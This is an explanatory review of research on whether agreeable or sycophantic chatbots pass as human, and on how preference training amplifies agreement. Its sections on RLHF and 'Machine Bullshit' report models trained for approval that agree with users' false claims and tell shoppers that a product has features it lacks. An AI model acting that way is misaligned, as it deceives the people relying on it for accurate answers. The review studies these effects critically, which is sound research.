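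The systems also sounded different. Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they seldom said "um" or audibly breathed. To test the effect of voice, the researchers had text-to-speech software perform written dialogues, some lightly adapted from real human conversations and others written by GPT-4o. Listeners judged these performances human only about 26% to 38% of the time. Since many of the words had originally come from people, an artificial voice can evidently give a machine away even if what it says isn't unusually agreeable.

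The human recordings may not have been typical either. The researchers discarded many conversations in which people interrupted each other, because most of the systems couldn't interrupt. That made the comparison fairer in one respect but also removed some of the ruder human behaviour.

Listeners who were most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. In typed tests, knowledge of language models has had no such consistent effect. Perhaps experience helps more when there is a voice to recognize, but the listeners who knew AI well may have differed in other ways, such as age, and younger listeners also did better.

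### A Turing test with software as the judge

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, replaced human judges with a classifier, a program that learns to sort text into categories. They took real replies by users of X, Bluesky and a Reddit politics forum, and had nine open models write one-sentence replies to the same posts in the style of the same users. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of reply apart.

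When the models had a description of the user they were imitating, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Pagan and colleagues tried, in five cumulative steps, to make the models harder to detect.

| Step | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A bare request for a reply | Starting point |
| Add a description of the user | Little change, sometimes a slight rise |
| Add ten of the user's earlier replies | Fell by about 2 to 6 points |
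| Add relevant material from the user's earlier posts | Fell by a further 2 to 10 points |
| Train the model further on real replies | Mixed |

Finally, they had each model write 20 replies to every post and used a second classifier to choose the one that looked most human. This usually lowered detection accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but software could still generally detect the machines with 70% to 80% accuracy.

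The description of the user helped surprisingly little, given how much a persona prompt helped GPT-4.5 against human interrogators, but the tasks were different. GPT-4.5 only had to seem like a person, and its persona had already worked on earlier judges. Pagan's models had to write like particular people, and their judge was trained on thousands of real examples and had no stereotype of a teenager for them to match.

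The replies that were hardest to detect as machine-written were less similar in meaning to what the real users had written. When Pagan and colleagues instead chose the reply closest in meaning to the real one, it was not consistently harder to detect.

To find out what distinguished the machines from people, the researchers trained another classifier on interpretable features such as word length, emojis and toxicity (a software score for abusive language). Toxicity was among the most useful features on all three platforms. A separate analysis of vocabulary found differences in categories such as affection, optimism and positive emotion. Better prompts removed many of the differences in topic and format, but those in toxicity and emotional tone persisted.

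Edwards's article summed up this study by calling an overly friendly tone the most persistent giveaway, but the paper supports a weaker claim. It ranks features by how much they helped the classifier, and a feature can help whether machines have more of it or less. Pagan and colleagues never report whether the chatbots or the people were more toxic. The chatbots were probably no ruder than people arguing about politics on Reddit, but that is an inference from how companies train chatbots.

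The most suggestive result is that the base versions of Llama and Mistral, which had learned only to predict text, were harder to detect than the versions that had also gone through instruction tuning. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than smaller ones. Pagan and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning adds regularities of style that make text look more like a machine's. An agreeable tone may be one of these regularities, but a preference for tidy sentences may be another.

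Eight of the nine models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest chatbots, and each reply was a single sentence. A software judge can also use differences that no person would notice. With the improved prompts, the best clue was average word length. The study shows that these models wrote differently from people, but it doesn't show that an interrogator would catch them.

### How raters' choices become a reward

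In preference training, raters first read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Nobody can rate every reply a chatbot might give, so engineers use the recorded choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which replies raters would like. The reward model is usually a language model adapted to give each reply a single numerical score (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

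The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For two replies, A and B, it says:

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A scores one point higher, it gives 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities. Engineers adjust the reward model until its scores give high probabilities to the choices that raters made.

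Engineers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. They also penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with, which limits how much it can change to get a higher score.

Direct preference optimization is a popular alternative that doesn't use a separate reward model. Engineers train the chatbot directly, making the replies raters chose more likely, relative to the starting model, than the ones they rejected. The method relies on the same formula for preferences, so if raters prefer agreement, the chatbot can still learn to agree.

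### How a small taste for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this training does to agreement. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with a reward model.) In the ideal case, where training finds the best balance between high scores and staying close to the starting model, each reply's new probability is proportional to:

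old probability × e^(β × score)

The number β (beta) measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. If there are just two possible replies, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, this becomes:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × score gap)

where the score gap is the agreeing reply's score minus the correcting reply's.

Suppose a user says that a sonnet has twelve lines. Before preference training, the model agrees 30% of the time and otherwise points out that a sonnet has fourteen. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that reply's score must be higher by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^0.2, or about 1.22. With β at 10, it multiplies them by e^2, or about 7.4.

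| β | Chance that the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The raters' preference for agreement never rose above 55%. The model ends up at 96% because it is trained to get high scores, not to reproduce the raters' split vote. Similarly, a canteen that can serve only one dish will serve soup to everybody if 55% of its customers prefer soup to salad.

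The same arithmetic works in reverse. If raters preferred the correction in 55% of comparisons, a β of 10 would reduce agreement from 30% to about 5%. If the model had agreed about sonnets only 1% of the time to begin with, the raters' original preference for agreement and the same β would raise that to just 7%. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that preference training has little effect on agreement when the model's answers hardly ever vary.

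A real model has countless possible replies with different scores, so raters can prefer the agreeing reply in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction. Suppose they prefer agreement by 55% to 45% in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth the agreeing reply is so foolish that 95% of them reject it. The agreeing reply leads by 0.2 points in each of the nine and trails by 2.9 points in the tenth, so correcting replies score higher on average.

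### Do raters have this taste, and does training amplify it?

Raters seem to like agreement. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) and Shapira and colleagues both cite this analysis. Cheng and colleagues also found that preference datasets reward the kinds of behaviour they had measured in advice.

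Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations. A rater may find the agreeing reply kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's opinion. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief as the user, and so think the agreeing reply is correct. If the second explanation matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, as chatbot users do when they rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

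Researchers have tested whether reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

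So on most questions these reward models gave truthful replies higher scores. Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score, which is another way to push toward high rewards. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction did. Overall, the model was more sycophantic after preference training than before it.

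This fits the formula, but it also shows that preference training doesn't make a model agree with everything. If an interrogator tests a witness by saying that a sonnet has twelve lines, a machine may well correct the error. Models seem more likely to agree on questions of taste or feeling, where neither the rater nor the reward model can check the answer, though this experiment didn't cover them.

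Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, show that training a model for approval can make it much more likely to give users a welcome answer that is false or unsupported. They compared Llama-3-8b, a fairly small model, before and after training to satisfy users of an imaginary online shop. A shopper wanted some feature, such as 5G, and the model was either told whether the cheapest product had it or given no information about it. When it had no information, the model claimed that the feature was present in 21% of cases before training and 85% after. When it was told that the feature was missing, it still claimed that the feature was present in 12% of cases before training and 68% after.

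Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to answers on a multiple-choice test. They concluded that its "beliefs" about the products hadn't become much less accurate, but that its statements had mostly stopped reflecting them. The size of the effect is probably different in commercial products, because the experiment rewarded little besides immediate satisfaction, whereas companies also train their chatbots to be accurate.

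Besides preference training, system prompts and instruction tuning can also make a chatbot agreeable. The formula explains how a model can become more agreeable than anyone intended, but not how much of a particular chatbot's manner came about this way.

### Do agreeable characters agree more?

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) looked for a connection between agreeableness and sycophancy in characters played by language models. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 open models play each one.

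Each model first rated how well 40 statements from a standard personality questionnaire described each character. The statements covered trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, and the ratings together gave the character an agreeableness score. Then, in character, the model responded to 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked, "Don't you agree?" Software scored each response 1 for full agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. The average was the character's sycophancy score.

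In 9 of the 13 models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. The correlation, which would be 1 if the two scores rose together perfectly, ranged in those nine from 0.22 to 0.87, with the highest in Llama 3.1 8B. The other four included the smallest and largest models. The smallest agreed with everything, whichever character it was playing, so its characters could not differ in sycophancy. The largest, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.48. It was the only model above 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell whether large models generally behave this way or this one is unusual.

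The sycophancy score is also too broad, because it counts any agreement with the user's opinion, including agreement the model would have expressed anyway. A kindly character who agrees that neighbours should help each other isn't flattering anyone. So the study is better evidence that agreeable characters agree more, which is almost true by definition, than that they say things they have reason to doubt.

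More surprisingly, in all nine models where agreeableness went with sycophancy, the default assistant, which had no persona, agreed more than the average character did. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36% for sycophancy as the default assistant and averaged only 5% in character. Of its 275 characters, 273 were less sycophantic than the default, including most of the accommodating mediators. Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona gives the model something to anchor its behaviour. Some of the drop may be measurement error, because the software looked for keywords and could have missed agreement that a character expressed in an unusual way. In Gemma 3 1B, which was not one of the nine, personas raised the average from 37% to 59%.

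If larger chatbots behave like Llama, a persona prompt in a Turing test may make a model less agreeable even if the prompt never mentions agreeableness. GPT-4.5, playing a subdued teenager, might have agreed with interrogators less than the ordinary assistant would, just because it was playing a character. An experimenter who wants to know how agreeableness affects a machine's chances of passing should therefore compare an agreeable character with a disagreeable one, not either one with the default assistant.

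## Does making a chatbot more agreeable change how often it is taken for human?

Making a chatbot more agreeable has not reliably changed how often people take it for human. Two experiments tested this directly, with participants who didn't know which of their partners were machines. In the first, at the University of Monterrey in Mexico, the agreeable chatbot was judged human most often, but its lead was small enough to be due to chance. In the second, much larger experiment, supportive and argumentative chatbots were judged human about equally often.

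### Three characters in Monterrey

León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness*, had GPT-4o play three young women: disagreeable Valentina, neutral Emilia and agreeable Camila. They translated a prompt from Jones and Bergen's 2023 game into Spanish, added Mexican slang, local news and popular music, and gave each character her own life story, typical of upper-middle-class young people in Monterrey. They set each character's agreeableness by rating from 1 to 5 how well she fit nine statements from a standard personality questionnaire, such as "Starts quarrels with others".

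The interrogators were 102 students aged 18 to 24. Each sat alone in a soundproof room and chatted for five minutes with each of the three characters, in varying order. They knew that a witness might be a person or a machine, but not that all three were machines. In another room, a researcher entered each message into ChatGPT and retyped the reply. The researcher also repeated the character's instructions before every reply, because ChatGPT had drifted from them in trials.

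After each chat, the interrogator said whether the witness was human. At the end, the interrogator chose the witness who had seemed most human.

| Character | Judged human | Chosen as most human |
|---|---|---|
| Valentina (disagreeable) | 53 of 102 (52.0%) | 30 votes |
| Emilia (neutral) | 58 of 102 (56.9%) | 23 votes |
| Camila (agreeable) | 65 of 102 (63.7%) | 49 votes |

The number of "human" verdicts rises in the order the researchers predicted. But if all three characters were equally convincing, chance would still produce differences at least this large about 23% of the time (their chi-square test gave a value of 2.916, p = 0.233). A test for a steady rise suits the prediction better, but its p-value of about 0.09 is still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

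The experiment was too small to show whether agreeableness changes how often a chatbot is taken for human. Camila led Valentina by 12 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 2 points in Valentina's favour to 25 in Camila's. The researchers would have needed roughly 270 independent verdicts on each character to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points.

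The votes are stronger evidence. If the characters had been equally convincing, each would have expected 34 votes, so the test is:

χ² = (30 − 34)²/34 + (23 − 34)²/34 + (49 − 34)²/34 ≈ 10.65

That gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the interrogators' preferences were probably real. The weaker result for the verdicts is consistent with this, because an interrogator who judged all three witnesses human could still vote for the most convincing one. As a rough check, signal detection theory can predict the votes from the rates at which interrogators judged the three characters human. It predicts about 41 votes for Camila, 33 for Emilia and 28 for Valentina, and the actual votes differ from these by no more than chance would allow.

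### Was it Camila's agreeableness?

The paper's title says that high agreeableness makes a chatbot more likely to pass for human. Nobody has shown this with the verdicts, and the votes show only that students found one character more human than the others.

The chi-square test also treats the 306 verdicts as if each came from a different person, but each interrogator gave three, and a trusting interrogator may have called everybody human. Cochran's Q is designed for repeated verdicts like these. With the totals above, it equals 218 divided by the number of interrogators who gave mixed verdicts, calling some witnesses human and others machines. The result would be significant only if 36 or fewer interrogators did so, and we would expect about 75 if each interrogator's verdicts were unrelated to one another. León-Domínguez and colleagues don't give the number, so the difference might still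 be significant, but only if about two thirds or more of the interrogators gave all three characters the same verdict.

The researchers compared the votes in pairs, as though a separate group of 102 people had voted on each character. But every vote for Camila was a vote that Valentina didn't get. Comparing their 49 and 30 votes directly gives a p-value of about 0.03, not the published 0.006, and 0.03 is unconvincing when there are three pairs to compare. Camila's 49 to 23 lead over Emilia remains convincing, with a p-value of about 0.002. There is therefore stronger evidence that Camila, the agreeable character, beat the neutral Emilia than that she beat the disagreeable Valentina.

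The pre-test casts doubt on whether Camila was much more agreeable than Emilia. Fifty other students rated the characters' agreeableness, and the paper gives two different sets of scores. Emilia scored 4 and Camila 4.12 in one set, and they scored 4.15 and 4.75 in the other. In both, students found even the "neutral" Emilia fairly agreeable. If the first set is right, agreeableness can hardly explain why Camila got twice as many votes.

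The characters' settings are odd too. In her prompt, Camila scored 4 out of 5 for being considerate, cooperative, helpful, forgiving and trusting, but also 4 for finding fault with others and for being cold and aloof. Valentina scored 5 for rudeness and starting quarrels, but only 1 for fault-finding and coldness. The researchers may have forgotten to reverse the scale for two of the unfriendly statements, either in the prompts or only in the published tables. If the prompts matched the tables, the experiment compared a kind but critical character with a rude one who seldom found fault.

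The researchers originally had a fourth character, Daniela, whom they had designed to be very agreeable. They dropped her and kept Camila, who had inspired the most trust in the pre-test. So they chose their agreeable character partly because she inspired trust, which might itself help a chatbot seem human.

The study also used only one character at each level of agreeableness. Camila's life story may have been more believable than the others, and recruiting more interrogators wouldn't rule that out. The researchers would have needed several characters at each level, or the same life story in all three prompts.

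The interrogators' reasons suggest that several things influenced their judgements. One had noticed lower-case openings, spelling mistakes, swearing and the slang word "wey", roughly "dude". Another thought the pauses before replies were natural, though their length depended partly on how fast the researcher typed. Others mentioned warmth. One liked that the witness had asked a question, and felt that it understood their feelings.

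Because the study had no human witnesses, nobody knows how often the Monterrey students would have judged real people human. This is a serious problem for the researchers' suggestion that Camila came close to the level of real people, since they compared her 63.7% with the 66% and 67% that people had scored in Jones and Bergen's English-language experiments. It matters less for comparing the three characters, because an interrogator's general readiness to answer "human" affects all three.

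### Supportive and contrarian teammates

The second experiment varied the chatbots' manner more cleanly. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into groups of three for ten-minute typed discussions. Many groups included one or two AI agents under ordinary names such as Kevin or Bob. The groups ranked survival gear for an imagined plane crash, debated who a self-driving car should save, or made up a film plot.

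Some agents had instructions to be supportive, with phrases such as "Good idea" and "Thanks for sharing". Others were contrarian and wrote things like "not convinced" or "whatever". The rest of the prompt was the same for both and called for casual language, occasional mistakes and no more than 20 words at a time. Neither kind of agent had a life story.

Participants noticed the difference in manner, rating supportive agents 5.77 for supportiveness on a seven-point scale and contrarian agents 4.47. But this difference had almost no effect on whether they thought an agent was human. In groups of two people and one agent, participants, who could also answer "not sure", judged the supportive agent to be an AI 27% of the time and the contrarian agent 28%.

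When participants rated how human the agents seemed, supportive ones scored 5.16 and contrarian ones 5.04, a difference that could easily be chance. Trust ratings differed much more, at 5.57 for supportive agents and 4.87 for contrarian ones. A supportive manner made an agent more trusted without making it seem noticeably more human. This weakens the suspicion that Camila won in Monterrey because the researchers had picked a trustworthy character.

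Participants gave roughly 170 verdicts on each kind of agent in these groups, so the experiment doesn't rule out a true difference of about ten points in either direction. They also didn't know that any teammate might be an AI until the researchers asked them afterwards. An interrogator in a Turing test would be looking for signs of a machine from the start, and could insult a witness to see how it responded.

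In the same groups, a positive tone was a valid cue that a teammate was an AI. An increase of one standard deviation roughly tripled the odds, other features being equal, but participants' verdicts had little relation to tone. The researchers had partly created this cue by instructing some of the agents to be affirming. "Disagree" was one of the most distinctive words in explanations from people who had correctly identified an AI, so some of them may have found disagreement artificial.

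Two related studies add little independent evidence. In *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), participants correctly identified 28.3% of supportive agents and 28.8% of contrarian ones, but the plausible range for each figure is about 18% to 42%. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 224 students. It has the same ethics approval number as the experiment by Yan and colleagues, so the studies may share participants.

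### When people play the machine

Two older studies examined how people are mistaken for machines. Jacquet, Baratgin and Jamet (2019), in *Cooperation in Online Conversations*, had one student play both witnesses, a "human" and an "AI", for 86 native English speakers. He chatted normally as the human but followed a rule that made him a worse conversationalist as the AI.

Under one rule, he gave too little information. Asked whether he had pets, he might answer, "Maybe. Do you?" This is a failure of compliance, and it didn't reliably give him away, since 17 of 30 participants (57%) identified the supposed AI. Under another rule, he ignored everything said earlier in the conversation, and 20 of 27 (74%) identified him. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance, but only the second was clearly better than guessing. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that people assume an uninformative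 partner is bored or rude. They cite earlier research in which rude or obscure programs seemed surprisingly human.

Lortie and Guitton (2011), in *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor*, looked at nine people whom at least one judge at the Loebner Prize had taken for a machine. Judges mistook them for machines in 16 of their 57 conversations. Their greetings, acknowledgements, positive-emotion words and aggressiveness did not differ significantly between those 16 conversations and the other 41. With nine people, though, the researchers could have detected only large differences.

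The judges' own behaviour varied more, and they were more aggressive in conversations where they decided they were talking to a machine. Rudeness can therefore result from suspicion as well as influence it. This is a good reason to prefer experiments that assign witnesses a level of politeness over counts of who happened to be rude.

### Why do some reports suggest that niceness exposes machines?

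In AI21 Labs' online game, partners judged overly polite people to be human slightly less often than average, and rude people considerably more often. In Monterrey, the agreeable character, Camila, did best. The simplest explanation, though not the only one, is that her success had little to do with agreeableness, so the two results don't conflict. If so, her advantage should disappear when researchers repeat the experiment with several characters at each level of agreeableness.

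One possible explanation is that warmth makes a witness seem human, while servility makes it seem like a machine. Suppose an interrogator says that their dog has died and later insists that Lisbon is in Spain. Both a warm witness and a servile one would express sympathy about the dog, but the warm one would say that Lisbon is in Portugal, while the servile one would agree that it is in Spain. Researchers could test this explanation by varying warmth and servility separately. If it is right, interrogators should judge a witness human more often when it is warmer and less often when it is more servile.

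Camila's settings made her kind but inclined to find fault, which happens to fit this account. The supportive agents in the group discussions fit it less well. They had instructions to disagree gently when necessary, so they were warm without being entirely servile, but they seemed hardly more human than the contrarian agents.

Servility should also be easier to detect when an interrogator provokes the witness. Jannai and colleagues found that players who used rude or vulgar language identified 63.6% of bots, compared with 60% for players overall. This result fits that prediction, but these players were also slightly better at recognizing people, so they may just have been better judges.

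*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) lends some support to the distinction, because its participants viewed only some aspects of sycophancy positively. It also raises the possibility that people are less likely to notice sycophancy when they are the ones being flattered, because agreement seems reasonable to someone who thinks they are right. If so, people who only read the transcript should catch a servile machine more often than the interrogator does.

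Agreeableness may instead help up to a point and then hurt. If so, an experiment with five or more levels of agreeableness should find that judges choose "human" most often somewhere in the middle, probably near the level they expect of people in that situation. Giving way a little might help, whereas if the servility account is right, any amount should hurt. The Monterrey experiment couldn't test this, because Camila's friendly traits were set at 4 out of 5 and the researchers had dropped the very agreeable Daniela.

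In *GIFT-AI*, Geoghegan (2026) describes a classroom exercise in Sweden in which master's students questioned a classmate and a GPT-4o persona that might be friendly, neutral, devious or apathetic. The students usually spotted the machine quickly, and often complained that it overdid its personality by being too enthusiastic or too indifferent. This suggests that exaggeration gave the machine away, rather than friendliness itself. But Geoghegan gives no counts, and many students knew how the classmate normally wrote.

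Casual wording may also hide agreeableness. "omg no, poor you" and "I'm so sorry to hear that. That must be incredibly difficult" are both sympathetic, but only the second sounds like an assistant. If judges object to agreeableness mainly when it comes in formal, polished sentences, making a witness more agreeable should lead judges to take it for human less often when it writes formally, but make little difference when it writes casually.

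This would explain why supportive and contrarian agents did equally well, since both wrote casually and made mistakes. It could also explain why people complain about ordinary chatbots, whose agreeableness usually comes with careful grammar. It can't explain why an agreeable character would do better than a neutral one, so it accounts for Camila's votes only if something other than her agreeableness won them. Neither experiment tested this explanation by including formal versions of the same characters. The persona prompts in other Turing tests don't test it either, because they change character and writing style together.

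Finally, norms differ between cultures and settings. A student in Monterrey may expect friendliness from someone who seems to be another local student, while a player with two minutes to unmask a stranger online may expect mockery. If this explains the conflict, being agreeable should get the same chatbot taken for human more often in one setting and less often in another, and judges' expectations, recorded beforehand, should predict which.

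Comparing Mexican students with players of an English-language game can't test this, because the language, the models, the time limit and the task also differed. Yan and colleagues recruited mainly from Europe and Africa and found no reliable difference in accuracy between regions, but that doesn't show whether people in some regions found the supportive agents more human. A better test would keep the chatbot and the judges' nationality the same and change only the occasion, for example by presenting the witness as a hotel receptionist in half the games and as a fellow guest in the rest.

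## When people know they are talking to a machine, does agreement make it seem more human?

People who know they are talking to a machine usually like it better and feel better understood when it agrees with them. It is much less clear whether they also find it more human, because most experiments with openly identified chatbots didn't measure this. The closest evidence is about praise rather than agreement. In one experiment, chatbots that complimented people gave them a somewhat stronger sense of human contact.

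### Identity, human-likeness, liking and trust

Suppose a bank's chatbot introduces itself as a chatbot, then jokes with a customer about her lost card. She knows it is software, but she may still think it talks just like the man at her old branch. She may enjoy the chat but distrust the chatbot's advice about her pension. She may also trust the bank's automated balance messages completely without finding them human or enjoyable.

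| Judgement | Question | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived identity | Is this a person or a machine? | A verdict, as in a Turing test |
| Perceived human-likeness | How much is it like a person? | Ratings, for example of how far it gives a sense of human contact |
| Liking | Do I enjoy it and want more of it? | Ratings of satisfaction, or a choice between chatbots |
| Trust | Is it reliable, and does it mean well? | Ratings of competence, honesty and integrity |

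People who have been told they are talking to a chatbot already know what it is, so agreement can change only the other three judgements. As with ELIZA, people can respond to a program as if it were a person without believing that it is one. They can also know that a program is a machine and still hold false beliefs about it. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, quote a user who warned that vulnerable people may come to believe the chatbot has feelings for them.

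The judgements can change independently because they depend on different things. Agreement can please people by supporting their opinion, whatever they think of the speaker. A joke can make a chatbot seem more human without making its answers more reliable. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that human-like design made chatbots seem more human, but didn't increase engagement or trust everywhere. The paper suggests that seeming human helps only when people also think the chatbot is competent and shares their goals.

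### How human does the wording sound?

Wording seems to matter more than a face or a name. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight versions of an AI adviser, varying whether the photo, name and wording were human or machine-like. People rated the fully human-like version as more human than one with the same photo and name but machine-like wording. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which means a random person who saw the fully human-like version would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the other about 61% of the time. The version with only a human photo and name scored slightly below the fully machine-like version.

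Other researchers measure the text itself. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, used the language model GPT-2 to compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

human-like tone = ln [(P(He said + text) + P(She said + text)) ÷ P(It said + text)]

P is a probability and ln is the natural logarithm. If the two human versions together are three times as probable as the "It said" version, the score is about 1.1. "Hello!" scores above zero, and computer code scores below zero. The scores matched the judgements of four people who labelled a sample of texts as human-like or not.

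Cheng and colleagues then scored how human-like the tone was in more than 400,000 examples from collections in which people had compared chatbots' answers. The preferred answers had a less human-like tone on average, though the difference was no more than about 4% in any collection. People may have chosen them for other reasons, since answers that open with pleasantries often contain less information. In a smaller study, participants preferred the less human-like answer in 40% of comparisons and the more human-like one in 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some liked the more human-like answers for being friendly, while one disliked an AI implying that it was sorry when it couldn't feel anything.

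Human-like tone correlated with warmth (0.45) and more strongly with social closeness (0.87). It also correlated with low status, so the more human-sounding texts read more like someone asking than someone giving orders. By this measure, a warm and deferential chatbot sounds quite human.

But this does not measure whether a judge would think a person wrote the text. Cheng and colleagues give an answer beginning "Happy to help!" as an example of extremely human-like tone. An interrogator today might well take the same words as a sign of a chatbot. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it learned how people write before chatbots made such phrases familiar.

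### Praise and agreement have different effects

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a chatbot can adopt a user's position or praise the user without doing both. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot, for about six minutes on average. Half the chatbots took the participant's side after hearing it, and half kept giving arguments for and against. Within each half, some were warm and complimentary, and others were professional and neutral.

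Participants rated social presence, the feeling of being in contact with someone, on a seven-point scale. Complimentary chatbots averaged 4.10 and neutral ones 3.56, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. So praise, or the warmer and less formal style that came with it, made talking to what participants knew was a machine feel somewhat more like contact with a person. Sun and Wang do not report whether agreement had the same effect, but they cite earlier work by Neururer and colleagues in which agreeable behaviour could make chatbots seem more human but also deceptive.

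Agreement made participants less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in what the chatbot wrote. The effect of agreement on perceived authenticity depended on whether the chatbot also complimented them.

| Chatbot's manner | Authenticity when it took the user's side | Authenticity when it gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The difference between the two rows is statistically significant (p = 0.033). But the published standard errors imply p-values of about 0.09 and 0.19 for the individual rows, so neither is convincing by itself. The evidence that praise makes agreement seem less authentic is therefore stronger than the evidence that neutral agreement seems authentic in its own right.

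A low authenticity score doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot seemed less human. Participants rated whether its replies felt artificial, whether they seemed insincere, and whether it was pretending to please. A human flatterer could also score badly on the last two.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They asked 804 people to imagine being in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Each participant read one AI reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. The reply was written either impersonally or in the style of a close friend.

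The researchers measured moral trust, the belief that the AI is honest and well-meaning, on a scale from 0 to 7. An impersonal reply that took the participant's side scored 0.61 points higher than an impersonal reply that said they were wrong. Compared with that same baseline, a friendly reply that said they were wrong scored 0.41 higher. If the two effects added up, a friendly reply that took their side would have scored 1.02 higher, but in the published estimates it scored only 0.39 higher. When the reply was friendly, taking the participant's side made almost no difference to moral trust.

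These estimates are imprecise, but they fit Sun and Wang's finding that agreement seems less authentic when the manner is warm. Perhaps people expect a friend to take their side, so they learn little from it. The friendly style had no clear effect on how right participants thought they were, while replies that took their side raised this by about two points on a seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues varied how human-like the replies were, but did not ask participants how human the replies seemed.

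### Is it agreement that people like, or criticism that they dislike?

In a second experiment by the same researchers, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They rated the sycophantic version's answers about 9% higher for quality and said they were more likely to use it again. But the other version was told to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so people may have disliked being criticized more than they enjoyed agreement.

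Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one and, in some studies, a challenging one. All three had the same instructions on tone and conversational style, but the neutral AI's replies went through an extra step that removed affirming language, so they may still have sounded less warm.

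In the first of their five studies, 228 people rated how much they wanted different kinds of support when seeking advice. They wanted emotional support (d = 0.77) and validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated it higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and validation (d = 0.73), but not for practical information.

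An AI that agreed with people therefore gave them more of what they usually want from friends. It didn't necessarily seem more like a human friend, since a dog can comfort people without seeming human.

Another study followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those with an AI had twelve conversations with it. Participants with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic AI, the gap was 0.13 points. People felt slightly better understood by the AI as the weeks went on, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

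In the last study, 500 people tried all three AIs without labels and chose one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say they chose it because it understood them best, but no more likely than others to cite useful advice. Ibrahim and colleagues report no ratings of how human the AIs seemed, so these results concern liking and feeling understood.

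*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. The "objective" version was meant to put accuracy ahead of agreement. A mildly sycophantic version raised concerns gently, and a strongly sycophantic one never contradicted the user. In the first of two studies, 200 people discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions.

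On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect than each of the others, and about half a point lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one, which agreed with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of cases on three tests. Extra agreement may have added little because the ordinary version was already so agreeable.

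The objective version was also instructed to be direct and to skip unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. Their questionnaire covered respect, trust, satisfaction and persuasiveness, but not human-likeness.

In the second study, 198 people got feedback from one of the four versions on emails they had written. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words to their emails on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. The reported results are about the emails, so they can't show which version seemed more human either.

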